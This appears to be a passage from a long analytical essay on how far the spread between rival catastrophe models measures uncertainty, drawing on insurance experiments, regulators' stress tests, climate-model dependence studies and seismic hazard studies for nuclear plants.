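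For one-year contracts, average premiums were 25% higher with the agreed range than with the agreed 1%, and 30% higher with the conflicting estimates. Both increases were statistically significant. However, an insurer with no dislike of ambiguity could have produced most of this effect by averaging 0.5% and 2%, because the average, 1.25%, justifies a premium 25% higher than a probability of 1% does.

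Cabantous and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the tests after subtracting the expected loss from each premium. Premiums were still significantly higher in the ambiguous cases. But the researchers give the expected loss in those cases as $1,125, whereas 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250, so they may have subtracted too little. Median premiums are stronger evidence of a dislike of ambiguity, because they were between 50% and 92.5% higher in the ambiguous cases, much more than averaging would explain.

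There is weaker evidence that conflict between experts raises prices more than agreed vagueness does. Gajdos and Vergnaud, in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, trace the idea to the psychologist Michael Smithson, who found support for it in experiments with students. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, then surveyed 78 French actuaries, who charged more when estimates conflicted than when experts agreed on an imprecise forecast. The later American experiment did not clearly repeat the result. This table shows how much more participants charged for conflicting estimates than for an agreed range:

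| | One-year contract | Twenty-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | +8.5% | +30.4% |
| Hurricane | +13.9% | +16.3% |
| House fire | −8.3% | −29.4% |
| All three | +4.5% | +2.7% |

Only the two house fire results are statistically significant, and they are in the opposite direction. Each combination of hazard and version had only about 27 answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect for hurricanes.

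The participants also interpreted disagreement differently depending on the hazard. For house fires, 58% agreed that both firms had done their work very well when the firms gave the same probability, compared with 20% when they conflicted. There was no significant difference for floods or hurricanes. Insurers have plenty of claims data on house fires, so they may reasonably suspect that one of two conflicting firms has made a mistake, but two good firms could easily disagree about hurricanes. This pattern fits the case for reading the spread as uncertainty, which is strongest where evidence is thin.

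When insurers raise premiums to account for ambiguity, they often do so crudely. Dietz and Niehörster describe a 1992 survey by Hogarth and Kunreuther in which most of the actuaries who explained their reasoning started from the expected loss. Most of those then made a rough adjustment, such as adding 25%.

Homeowners' premiums provide further evidence. Heitfield compared the spread of the Florida models with premiums in 560 ZIP codes in 2019 and 2021, allowing for expected losses, house prices and other local differences. If the spread in 2021 had been 10% smaller, a typical homeowner would have paid about $50 to $90 less a year, on a premium of roughly $3,200. Some vendors made major updates to their models between the two years. The $50 estimate is more convincing because it uses only changes within each ZIP code over that period, which removes the effect of fixed differences between places.

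But these results do not show that insurers were charging for ambiguity. Florida insurers have to justify their rates to the state with an approved model. When the models' loss estimates are further apart, an insurer can choose a model with a higher estimate and ask for a higher rate. An insurer that did not mind ambiguity would have the same incentive, and Heitfield says he cannot separate the two explanations with his data.

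### How supervisors use rival models

In 1997, the rating agency Moody's described comparison with other models as one way to evaluate a catastrophe model, according to *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record*. Supervisors now use similar comparisons to look for insurers that depend too heavily on one view of the risk.

According to Cundy, in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) uses stress tests that draw on a wider set of catastrophe models than those of the dominant vendors. This helps the PRA see whether an insurer is relying too much on one of those vendors. The PRA also challenges the vendors' views with its own research, including work on whether US hurricanes come in clusters.

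In its 2019 stress test, the PRA gave large insurers and Lloyd's syndicates the same set of disasters, including three US hurricanes with an estimated market loss of £139 billion. In *Insurance Stress Test 2019 and Covid-19 stress testing*, Gerken and Sweeney (2020) reported for the PRA that many firms made no explicit allowance for losses outside the standard models, such as the cost of handling claims. The allowances that other firms made varied greatly, even for portfolios with similar risks. The PRA planned to focus its reviews on firms that seemed to be using optimistic assumptions. The spread can help a supervisor decide which firms to question even if it does not measure uncertainty accurately.

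The PRA's 2022 test also covered cyber attacks, for which there is much less experience than for hurricanes. Insurance Day reported that insurers' estimates of the likelihood of extreme cyber losses varied widely. The PRA's *Insurance stress test 2022 feedback* said supervisors would use individual firms' answers to decide where to follow up.

Some researchers want regulators to encourage insurers to use more models. Cundy describes a computer simulation of the insurance industry by Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, in which moving from one available model to four halved uninsured risk and let 20% more insurers survive. With more models, insurers made different mistakes, so fewer of them failed together. Dickie Whitaker, who runs Oasis, an open-source platform for catastrophe models, told Cundy that reliance on a single model had if anything increased. He blamed Solvency II, the European Union's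 capital rules for insurers, because getting several models approved is expensive. The European supervisor EIOPA rejected that criticism. It was exploring open-source models for its own calibrations, but said that the quality of models mattered as well as their number.

Figures from Bermuda, one of the world's largest reinsurance markets, support Whitaker's claim about the trend. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk in Bermuda Report 2015* (2018) found that 51.6% of insurers used more than one model to add up their exposures. The Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025) put the share at 13.3%. The figures vary widely from year to year, probably because they cover only a few dozen insurers, but the share licensing both AIR and RMS fell every year from 2020 to 2024, from 61.7% to 34.8%. Bermuda has its own capital rules, so the cost of approval under Solvency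 II is unlikely to fully explain the decline.

Most of these insurers therefore do not routinely see a spread between vendors, although 41.3% have an in-house model they could compare with a vendor's. The insurers also add a margin to their modelled PMLs, partly to allow for model error. The average margin rose from 6.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024. The Bermuda Monetary Authority attributes the increase to rising claims costs, climate change and secondary perils, such as the flooding that follows a hurricane. It does not mention disagreement between models as a cause.

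## The case that the spread is too narrow because models share errors

Guy Carpenter urged insurers to use several models, but it also warned that the differences between models are a tempting but incomplete measure of uncertainty, because vendors share some of their data and scientific methods. If every model is 30% too low for the same reason, comparing them will not reveal the error.

### Why shared error drops out of the spread

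Suppose n vendors estimate the same loss, whose true value is θ. Vendor i's estimate is:

xᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ

Here b is the shared error, which is the same for every model, and eᵢ is the model's own error. The own errors average zero, have variance σ², and are independent of each other and of b. Nobody knows b, so let τ² stand for its expected square. The average of the estimates is x̄ = θ + b + ē, where ē is the average own error. Subtracting it from a single estimate gives:

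xᵢ − x̄ = eᵢ − ē

The true value and the shared error have both disappeared. The sample variance s² is the sum of the squares of these differences divided by n − 1. That sum equals Σeᵢ² − nē², which has an expected value of nσ² − σ², or (n − 1)σ². Therefore:

E[s²] = σ²

The error of the average is b + ē, and its expected square is:

E[(x̄ − θ)²] = τ² + σ²/n

Adding vendors shrinks the second term but does not change the first. The same algebra applies to the logarithms of losses, where a shared error changes every estimate by the same percentage and so does not change the ratio of the highest to the lowest.

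For example, suppose the true 1-in-100 loss is $10 billion and the errors specific to each of four models are −$1.2 billion, −$0.4 billion, +$0.4 billion and +$1.2 billion.

| Shared error | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 1.03 |
| −1 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 1.03 |
| −2 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 1.03 |

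When the shared error doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, the standard deviation doesn't change. An insurer that assumed the models were independent would put the standard error of the average at $0.52 billion in every row. In the last row, the average is wrong by nearly four times that, and the true loss is higher than all four estimates.

The 9% standard error calculated earlier for the average of the four Texas models depends on the same assumption, that the models share no error. If the shared error were typically as large as one model's own error, the standard error would be 20%.

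### How many independent models four vendors are worth

In this setup, the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). The average of n such models is only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent models, each with the same total error. That smaller number is the effective number of models:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many vendors enter the market, n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. The table applies the formula to four models. Its last column gives the probability, assuming normally distributed errors, that all four err in the same direction, which would put the true value outside their range.

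| Shared error relative to own error | ρ | Effective number of four models | Limit with unlimited models | Chance that the range misses the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | None | 12.5% |
| Equal | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 40% |
| Twice as large | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 63% |
| Three times as large | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 74% |

Even when four models are independent, the range of their estimates misses the true value one time in eight. If they also share an error twice the size of their individual errors, the range misses it more than half the time.

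An insurer can't tell from the vendors' output which row it is in, because the spread can be used to estimate σ but not τ. Estimating τ requires outside evidence about where the vendors get their inputs or how far the models are from the truth.

### Where shared errors could come from

Guy Carpenter divides the errors in a catastrophe model into four types, including numerical, sampling and specification error. Numerical error comes from approximations in the calculation, such as simulating too few years. Each vendor runs its own simulation, so this error is almost entirely specific to each model and shows up in the spread. Sampling error comes from the short historical record and is mostly shared between models. Specification error comes from choosing the wrong formula and could be shared or specific to one model.

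The fourth type, nonsampling error, comes from leaving out something relevant. Guy Carpenter's examples include tree damage, looting, cleanup costs, and courts reinterpreting policies after a disaster. If every vendor leaves out the same item, the omission doesn't widen the spread between their models.

The best-documented source of shared error is the hurricane record. All seven models in Heitfield's Florida comparison start from the same federal database of storm tracks. A rough calculation for Texas shows how large the shared error could be. Texas has had about 16% of the major hurricanes that struck the United States, according to Guy Carpenter, or about 16 of the 98 since 1851. A count of 16 has a random standard error of four storms, or 25%. If the true rate is 25% higher than the record suggests, every vendor that relies on the record will set its rate too low. On Cotality's loss curve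 for Texas, using the higher rate would raise the 1-in-100 loss by about 12%. This calculation covers only the number of storms, and the record is just as short for estimating how strong they can be.

Guy Carpenter also says that vendors share some scientific methods, but does not list them. The basic approach is older than any of the vendors, since Don Friedman was simulating disasters at the Travelers insurance company in the 1960s. Vendors have a limited number of published formulas to choose from, such as the nine wind field formulas that Watson and Johnson used.

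There is less evidence that vendors share claims data. An insurer that licenses two models could give its claims to both vendors, and in some years more than 40% of Bermuda's insurers used both AIR and RMS. This suggests that the vendors' claims data overlap, but no published figure shows by how much. Guy Carpenter argued for using several models partly on the grounds that vendors have different data on damage.

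People have moved between firms. Karen Clark founded two of the competing vendors, and when Friedman retired, Guy Carpenter hired some of his colleagues. Whether they carried errors with them is unknown. Clark's second firm produced the Florida flood estimate that was about 13 times lower than five others, so a common founder does not guarantee similar estimates.

Florida's standards are a documented constraint on the models. For example, they call for a straight average of hurricane rates since 1900, so vendors that would have disagreed about whether the past century is a good guide to next year must all submit models that assume it is. This turns error specific to each model into error they all share, and the spread shrinks without any new knowledge about hurricanes.

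It's less clear that the standards caused the Florida models to converge. The gap between the models' 1-in-100 losses narrowed after 1996, but the earlier and later comparisons used different buildings. Guy Carpenter attributes the partial convergence it saw in the industry to modellers gaining data and experience. The standards also leave plenty of room for vendors' models to differ, as Heitfield's comparison of the approved models shows.

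The claim that vendors face commercial pressure not to be outliers is inferred from their incentives. In 2025 the Texas fund's board gave no weight to Verisk, whose estimates were the highest, and a vendor might respond to that by moving closer to its rivals. But the next round of updates raised the highest average annual loss for Texas and cut the lowest, whereas vendors worried about standing out would have moved towards the middle.

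Some sharing is justified. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that models should agree wherever good observations settle the matter. A vendor that ignored the federal storm record to be independent would have a worse model. Shared evidence usually makes each model more accurate, but the remaining error is then more likely to be common to all of them.

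### The spread beside a statistical estimate

One way to estimate the error missing from the spread is to compare the spread with how uncertain a single model should be, given its inputs. Vendors have been reluctant to estimate that uncertainty themselves. According to Guy Carpenter, no modeller at a 1997 conference in Bermuda was willing or able to quantify the uncertainty of a 1-in-100 loss.

Guy Carpenter did estimate the size of this uncertainty, in the ranges mentioned earlier: 60% to 190% of a model's estimate for a national portfolio, and 25% to 430% for a local one. Canadian Underwriter reported both ranges without a confidence level. Guy Carpenter calls them "two standard error" intervals and says such an interval has a 68% chance of containing the true value, because the two standard errors span the whole range, one on each side. A reader who took these for 95% ranges would think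 the models much more accurate than Guy Carpenter does.

On a log scale, the national range has a standard deviation of about 0.58 and the local range about 1.42. The four Texas models have a log spread of 0.17 at the 1-in-100 level. If 0.58 is the total error of one model and 0.17 is the part it doesn't share with the others, then the correlation between the models' errors, ρ, is about 0.91, and the four models provide about as much information as 1.07 independent ones. The true loss would fall outside their range about three times in four.

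The comparison should, if anything, understate the problem, because risk is harder to estimate for Texas than for the whole country. Guy Carpenter estimates that the uncertainty due to the short record is 2.5 times as wide for a portfolio in Texas alone as for a national one, and 1.8 times as wide for one in Florida.

There are good reasons not to rely on the 0.91, though. The Texas spread comes from only four numbers, and its 95% interval extends up to 0.64. A spread that wide would leave no room for shared error. The statewide Florida comparisons make it look unlikely, since the log measure was only 0.25 even in 1996, but most of the same vendors took part in them. Guy Carpenter itself calls its ranges crude. They update its 1999 estimate, which combined a statistical calculation of sampling error with assumptions about the other three types, so they still depend partly on judgement.

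The sampling part of the argument is better supported. David Miller's bootstrap, which measured only the uncertainty due to the short record, implies a log standard deviation of about 0.49, nearly three times the Texas spread. A vendor might reduce that uncertainty by using the physics of storms and the tracks of those that stayed at sea, but it would have to reduce it a great deal for the spread to be an adequate measure.

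The uncertainty ranges that vendors publish for their own models can also be too narrow. The three main vendors gave Florida's hurricane commission ranges for the state catastrophe fund's 1-in-100 loss. Guy Carpenter compared these with its own calculation and found all three too narrow, one of them by a very large margin.

### Climate models, where researchers can measure dependence

Nobody knows the true 1-in-100 hurricane loss, so researchers can't check vendors' estimates against it. Climate models are easier to check because they simulate the present climate as well as the future one. Researchers can compare each model's map of rainfall, for example, with observations and see whether different models are wrong in the same places.

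In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) compared the errors of 24 models used in international climate assessments. They took 35 quantities, including temperature, cloud and wind, averaged over 1979 to 1999. At each point on the map, they subtracted the observed value from the simulated one and divided by the observed standard deviation. For most quantities, the average correlation between two models' error maps was between 0.2 and 0.6.

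To turn the correlations into an effective number of models, they used the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations:

M_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

M_eff would be 24 if the 24 error maps were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. The result was about 7.5, and a second method gave about 9. But Pennell and Reichler first removed from each map the part that matched the average error of all the models. When they left this common error in, the eigenvalue method gave three to four. The lower figure is the relevant one for judging whether a spread is too narrow, because the spread does not include the error the models share.

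Even a count of three to four independent models overstates the accuracy of an average. If every pair of models had the same correlation ρ, the eigenvalue formula would reduce to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²), and a result of three to four for 24 models would imply a correlation of about 0.5. The formula given earlier for the error of an average uses ρ instead of ρ², so at that correlation the 24 models are equivalent to about two independent ones.

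Copied code was not the main cause of the climate models' shared errors. Nine pairs of models still had significantly correlated errors after the common part was removed, and the models in each pair came from the same research centre or shared code. But dropping six of these near-duplicates raised the effective number of models by less than 10%. These results suggest that teams can share most of their error without sharing code, by simplifying the same difficult processes in similar ways. Catastrophe models could therefore share errors even though vendors keep their code secret.

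Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found in *Climate model genealogy* that most models in the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with other models. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, the 2013 study's method groups models by the patterns of temperature and rainfall in their output, and the resulting family tree matches what is known about shared components. Although still dependent, the new models agreed better with observations than the old ones did.

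Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015), in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*, found that more than a quarter of the models they studied used some version of one atmosphere model. They also compared the distances between 36 models' outputs with the distances in randomly generated sets, and found that the real models did not look like a random sample.

Dependence between models can shift the centre of the estimates as well as narrow the range. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, studied climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The latest generation of models contained several large families with high sensitivity. Weighting each family equally, instead of each run, lowered the median sensitivity by 0.43°C.

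If dependence makes the spread too narrow, correcting for it might be expected to widen the range. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, found the opposite when they corrected for dependence and accuracy together. They gave each of 33 models this weight:

wᵢ = exp(−(Dᵢ/a)²) / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/c)²))

Each model's weight depends on Dᵢ, the distance between model i's output and observations, and Sᵢⱼ, its distance from model j. The constants a and c set how quickly the weights change with these distances. An exact copy of another model gets half the weight it would get alone. Under high emissions, weighting lowered the average warming by the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C and narrowed the likely range by 13%. Several models with high warming matched past observations poorly and received less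 weight.

Weighting of this kind cannot correct an error that all the models share, because it only redistributes influence among them. If all 33 are too warm or too cool, the weighted average will be too. Brunner and colleagues tested their method by treating models from the previous generation as if they were the real climate, and its skill rose by about 17%. This is a fair test of how the method handles differences between models, but the stand-ins for reality are also climate models, so an error common to both generations would not lower the measured skill.

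Annan and Hargreaves (2017) make the sharpest criticism of effective numbers in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, but they agree that climate models' errors are strongly related and that the models' average does not converge on reality as their number grows. If 19 models from an earlier generation were independent estimates scattered around the truth, their average would put climate sensitivity at 3.2°C, give or take 0.3°C, with 95% confidence, and building more models could make the estimate as precise as anyone liked.

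Annan and Hargreaves object that replacing the actual number of models with a smaller effective number repeats the mistake of treating models as independent estimates of the truth. Eight independent estimates would all fall on the same side of the truth only once in 128 times, so the models' range, 2.1°C to 4.4°C, would be a 99% confidence interval for climate sensitivity. Annan and Hargreaves find that much confidence unrealistic, given the limitations all climate models share.

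The objection is strong against an effective number of eight, which leaves out the common error, but weaker against three to four. Three independent estimates would all miss on the same side 25% of the time, and four would do so 12.5% of the time, so neither set is nearly certain to fall on both sides of the true value. The effective number also depends on the assumption that errors in simulating today's climate resemble errors in predicting the future, and Pennell and Reichler acknowledge evidence that the two may be largely unrelated.

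*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) describes "model democracy", which gives every climate model the same weight, as the prevailing approach despite growing evidence against it. It also reports no consensus on how to use present-day observations to narrow projections in general. Equal weighting can also mislead people about outliers. Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues note in *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* that when most models share components, one built differently may be closer to the truth than the average. An insurer that drops a vendor's catastrophe model only because it disagrees with the others may therefore lose its best evidence that the others share an error.

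### When many insurers use the same model

Insurers can also share errors, because many of them use the same vendor. Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019), in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, built the simulation that Cundy reported on. It contains insurers, reinsurers, customers and catastrophe bonds. Catastrophes strike at random in four equally risky regions. Every available risk model underestimates risk in one region and overestimates it in the other three, and each firm uses a single model. The researchers ran the simulation 400 times with one model available to the whole industry, then repeated those runs with two, three and four models, keeping the catastrophes the same.

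| Risk models in use | Events in which more than 10% of firms failed | The same, without reinsurance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 |

Mass failures were 63% rarer with four models in use than with one. The total number of failure events hardly changed, so the benefit came from preventing many firms from failing together. Without reinsurers, using four models instead of one cut mass failures by 72%.

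Each model in the simulation underestimates a different region, so the simulation assumes that models don't share errors, which is the point in dispute. If four real vendors all underestimated the same coast, insurers that divided their business among them would fail together much as they do in the top row. The results are good evidence that a shared error does harm, but they are not evidence that choosing a different vendor avoids it.

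In practice, insurers have been moving towards the top row. Heinrich and colleagues compiled the Bermuda Monetary Authority's survey results on vendor models:

| Share of insurers using | 2011 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 39.4% | 47.3% | 59.4% |
| Two models | 39.4% | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| Three models | 21.2% | 13.9% | 0% |

By 2017, 40.5% of the insurers used only RMS and 18.9% used only AIR. EQECAT, the third vendor, no longer appeared in the survey's results. An error in the RMS model would therefore have affected about four fifths of these insurers, including those that also used AIR. Researchers at Oxford and the insurer Amlin have studied this danger, which they call the "systemic risk of modelling".

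### Why a wide spread is still a warning

People who use the spread can accept that models share errors and still defend it as a minimum estimate of model uncertainty. If two models disagree about the same quantity, they cannot both be right, whatever errors they share. When the higher estimate is r times the lower, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of √r or more. This is because the ratio of the higher estimate to the truth, multiplied by the ratio of the truth to the lower estimate, equals r, so the two ratios cannot both be smaller than √r.

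For the Texas fund's 1-in-100 loss, the vendors' estimates differ by a factor of 1.44, so at least one vendor is wrong by a factor of 1.2 or more. For the frequency of extreme gusts, the models differ by a factor of 6.7, so at least one is wrong by a factor of about 2.6 or more. These conclusions hold whether or not the models' errors are independent, but they require the models to be estimating the same thing.

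A wide spread between models is good evidence that at least one is badly wrong, but a narrow spread is much weaker evidence that any of them is right, because the vendors may all have relied on the same mistake. An insurer could reasonably hold extra capital when its models disagree, but it shouldn't hold less just because they agree.

Using the spread to compare one risk with another is harder to defend. It works only if the errors models share tend to be large where each model's own errors are large, and there is reason to doubt that. Guy Carpenter expects much more uncertainty about earthquakes in the New Madrid zone of the central United States than about Atlantic hurricanes, which have many decades of data. Where few studies exist, every vendor may use the same ones, so the models could agree most closely about the risks that scientists understand least.

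## The case for explaining each gap before calling it uncertainty

Two hurricane models can give different losses for reasons other than uncertainty about hurricanes. An analyst may have entered a wooden house as brick in one model, or run last year's version of it. One model may include storm surge and the other leave it out. A programmer may have made a mistake. Learning more about hurricanes would not close any of these gaps, and an insurer that holds extra capital because of them is paying for differences it could have fixed.

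Some insurers and vendors therefore want users to find the cause of a gap before treating it as uncertainty. Users who know the cause can reject or adjust the weaker model and form their own estimate, which the industry calls a view of risk. Mistakes and mismatches like these can make the spread too wide, whereas shared errors make it too narrow. The outlying Florida flood estimate is an obvious one to investigate.

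### The British insurers' guide

In December 2011 the Association of British Insurers (ABI) published a guide for firms that use catastrophe models to set their capital under Solvency II. Industry practitioners wrote the guide, and it has no regulatory force. *Catastrophe models and solvency II*, by Chávez-López, an account director at the vendor EQECAT, summarises its advice. A firm may pay a broker to run its model, but it remains responsible for understanding the model. It should be able to explain its choice of model, record the settings it used, find out how the vendor tested the model, and check that any adjustments of its own still make sense.

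According to PropertyCasualty360, the guide also warned that simply blending several models' results may increase uncertainty and give a false sense of security. If two unbiased models have independent errors, averaging them equally is less accurate than using the better model alone whenever the other model's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large. An insurer that averages a sound model with a broken one makes its estimate worse and cannot tell this from the average.

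The same article, which argues the modellers' side, gives the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan as an example. Scientific consensus had ruled out an earthquake that large on that fault, so no blend of models would have allowed for it. But an insurer that studied one model in depth, which the article says some firms prefer, would have missed it too. Explaining the gaps between models cannot uncover an error that all the models share.

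The British Prudential Regulation Authority's *Internal Models* also says that a firm cannot justify an assumption only by calling it the industry standard or the model's default. If a model assumes by default that storms do not cluster, for example, the firm has to show that this assumption suits its own risks.

### Was Katrina a tail event?

Vendors argued publicly about one of their differences at the 2006 World Insurance Forum in Bermuda. PropertyCasualty360 reported that someone asked Hemant Shah of RMS whether Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before, was a tail event, one from the rare, extreme end of the exceedance curve. Shah said that the loss of roughly $60 billion was a tail event, partly because the levees had failed, but that the storm was not, because a category 4 hurricane in the Gulf is not particularly unusual.

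Karen Clark, then at AIR, said nearly the opposite. She said Katrina was not a tail event in terms of losses, because losses of that size had about a 3% chance of happening each year and the largest US storm in AIR's model cost more than $200 billion. But she considered it extreme as weather, because its radius was 30 miles, compared with about 10 for Andrew. The head of the insurer XL Capital likened the exchange to a "modeling war breaking out."

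Much of this disagreement was about words. Shah and Clark could have agreed on every number and still given different answers, because neither had said how rare a tail event must be or whether floods from broken levees should count. A more useful question would have been what yearly probability each model assigned to a $60 billion loss, with and without the levee failures. Any remaining gap would have been about the risk, as Clark's point about the radius already was. She said AIR would build that point into the version due that May.

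At the same forum, Richard Clinton of EQECAT instead warned that it was very dangerous for an insurer to pick one vendor and stake the whole company on its results. Vendors have more often told customers to look into the differences. After the hurricanes of 2017, Pete Dailey of RMS said in RMS's *Making it Clear* (2018) that a vendor with an outlying estimate must explain what caused it. He also said that RMS had done quite well on Hurricane Maria, where the outliers were most noticeable, so his own firm had little to explain.

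### RMS version 11

In 2011 RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model. *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011), by the broker Guy Carpenter, called it the largest version change in the vendor's history. PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011) reported that modelled losses rose by 20% to 100% for the portfolios RMS analysed. The broker Marsh gave the same typical range in Leader's Edge (2011), with extremes from a 50% fall to a 300% rise, and expected rises of 50% to 150% in Texas and along the Gulf. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that expected losses across Florida rose by only 6.5% and that the estimated wind risk fell in some coastal places, including Miami-Dade.

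Nakada (2011), of RMS, reported in *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* that the update raised the 1-in-100 loss for the whole insurance industry by about 50%. In the best public comparison of rival models, which covers a single fund in Texas, the highest of the four vendors' 1-in-100 losses is 44% above the lowest. One vendor's update therefore changed its estimate by about as much as rival vendors differ, though the first figure is national and the second covers one fund. The update also doubled expected losses on catastrophe bonds, on average. A bond pays out only when losses pass a high threshold, and a moderate rise in losses can make that much more likely.

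In some states, most of the change came from one component of the model. According to minutes in LPCIC (2011), RMS told a Louisiana insurance body that modeled average annual wind losses in the state had risen by 50%, mainly because of a new method for calculating how hurricanes weaken over land. Winds that die down more slowly do more damage inland.

AIR's chief executive, Ming Lee, told Insurance Journal that a dramatic change between versions should be a red flag. He said AIR had covered inland states from the start and had counted 65 hurricanes since 1900 that caused significant losses there. He told PropertyCasualty360 that customers were more troubled by the lack of a good explanation for RMS's changes than by their size. RMS admitted that insurers had found parts of the new version harder to understand than it had expected, and promised tools to "open the black box."

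Whether an explained gap still counts as uncertainty depends on who could have explained it, and when. Researchers can test how fast hurricanes weaken inland using wind measurements and claims from past storms. But an insurer in 2010 could not have found the problem with inland weakening in RMS's version 10 by checking its settings, because RMS had not yet finished the research. If version 11 was right, version 10 had put the industry's 1-in-100 loss a third too low. This was epistemic uncertainty in the ordinary sense, and better data later reduced it. A gap caused by a wrongly coded house is different, because the insurer already had the information needed to explain it.

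Bond investors demanded nearly the same return after RMS's version 11 doubled the modelled expected loss. Before the revision, they had typically demanded about 5% a year plus twice the expected loss, on top of the risk-free rate. Nakada found that bonds issued afterwards paid about 5% plus 0.9 times the new, doubled figure. He thought the old prices already included a margin for model uncertainty, and that the revision fell within it.

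### Two studies of earthquakes at nuclear plants

The best-documented attempt to explain a gap between rival models comes from American nuclear regulation. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised regulators to assess whether a large earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at all 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. It also asked the industry for an independent study, which the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) carried out for 56 of the sites.

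Both studies produced curves showing the yearly probability that shaking at a site would exceed each level. Livermore questioned 11 experts on how often earthquakes happen and five on how the ground moves. EPRI used six teams to assess how often earthquakes happen, and its own analysts chose the ground-motion models.

The studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's probabilities were consistently higher. The National Research Council, which reviewed the disagreement in 1997, described the differences between the mean curves as orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer. In its first comparison, in 1987, Livermore attributed the differences to the smallest earthquake each study counted, the ground-motion models, and a correction for local soil that only Livermore made. The Council pointed out that this explained why the answers differed, but not why competent analysts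 had chosen such different inputs.

Livermore got similar results when it ran the same inputs through both computer programs, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Basis For Recommendations* (1992), so the programs did not cause the gap. It came from the experts' inputs and from how much a few extreme answers affected the mean. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, Livermore's mean came from 2,750 curves, one for each combination of assumptions. The highest 21 curves contributed about half of that mean, the department reported. The highest curve put the yearly chance of shaking above 0.25g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) at 1 in 7.6, in a region where large earthquakes are rare.

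One expert's range for the time between Charleston earthquakes above magnitude 5 ran from 20 days to 2,290 years, the U.S. Department of Energy noted. It is unlikely that anyone believed in one every 20 days. Livermore had asked for the two constants in the standard formula for earthquake frequency, with a range for each:

log₁₀ N = a − bm

In the Gutenberg-Richter relation, log₁₀ N = a − bm, N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more. If a is 3.6 and b is 0.9, there is one earthquake a year above magnitude 4 and one above magnitude 7 every 500 years. Lowering only b, to 0.8, makes earthquakes above magnitude 7 happen every 100 years, but it also raises the number above magnitude 4 to 2.5 a year, which the historical record might rule out. Lowering a to 3.2 as well keeps that number at one a year and puts earthquakes above magnitude 7 about 250 years apart. An expert who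 gives separate ranges for a and b can easily imply rates of large earthquakes that he or she would immediately reject.

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore interviewed the experts again, showing them the earthquake record and asking how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. Sobel reported in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* that their preferred rates hardly changed but their ranges shrank a great deal. The mean yearly probability of shaking above 0.2g fell to between a fifth and a thirtieth of its old value. The new earthquake rates alone cut it by a factor of five. New ground-motion estimates cut it by a further factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site, though some of that reduction may reflect recent research rather than better questions.

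The National Research Council considered the remaining differences small enough to count as satisfactory agreement. But the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates* notes that Livermore's figures stayed systematically higher at yearly probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the range that usually matters most for plant safety. So the way Livermore questioned its experts explains most, but not all, of the original gap.

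### What the SSHAC report recommended

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993, and some of those involved wanted it to reconcile the two studies. The committee found no completely satisfactory explanation for the gap and instead wrote guidance for future studies, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). Its main conclusion was that such differences come from procedure rather than earth science.

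They recommended that experts evaluate every credible interpretation instead of defending their own. A small team, the technical integrator, is responsible for the final distribution. For the hardest questions, it also runs workshops where experts work out exactly what they disagree about, and independent reviewers follow the work as it proceeds. The experts have to agree that the distribution fairly represents what informed scientists think, even if they disagree about the right answer.

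That aim affects how much influence an outlier gets. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) mentions an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five with equal weights, that opinion would count for a fifth of the result. The paper suggests a weight of one in a hundred if the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would hold it. This is sensible when the outlier has no good evidence, but the majority can be wrong, as it was when it ruled out an earthquake like Tohoku.

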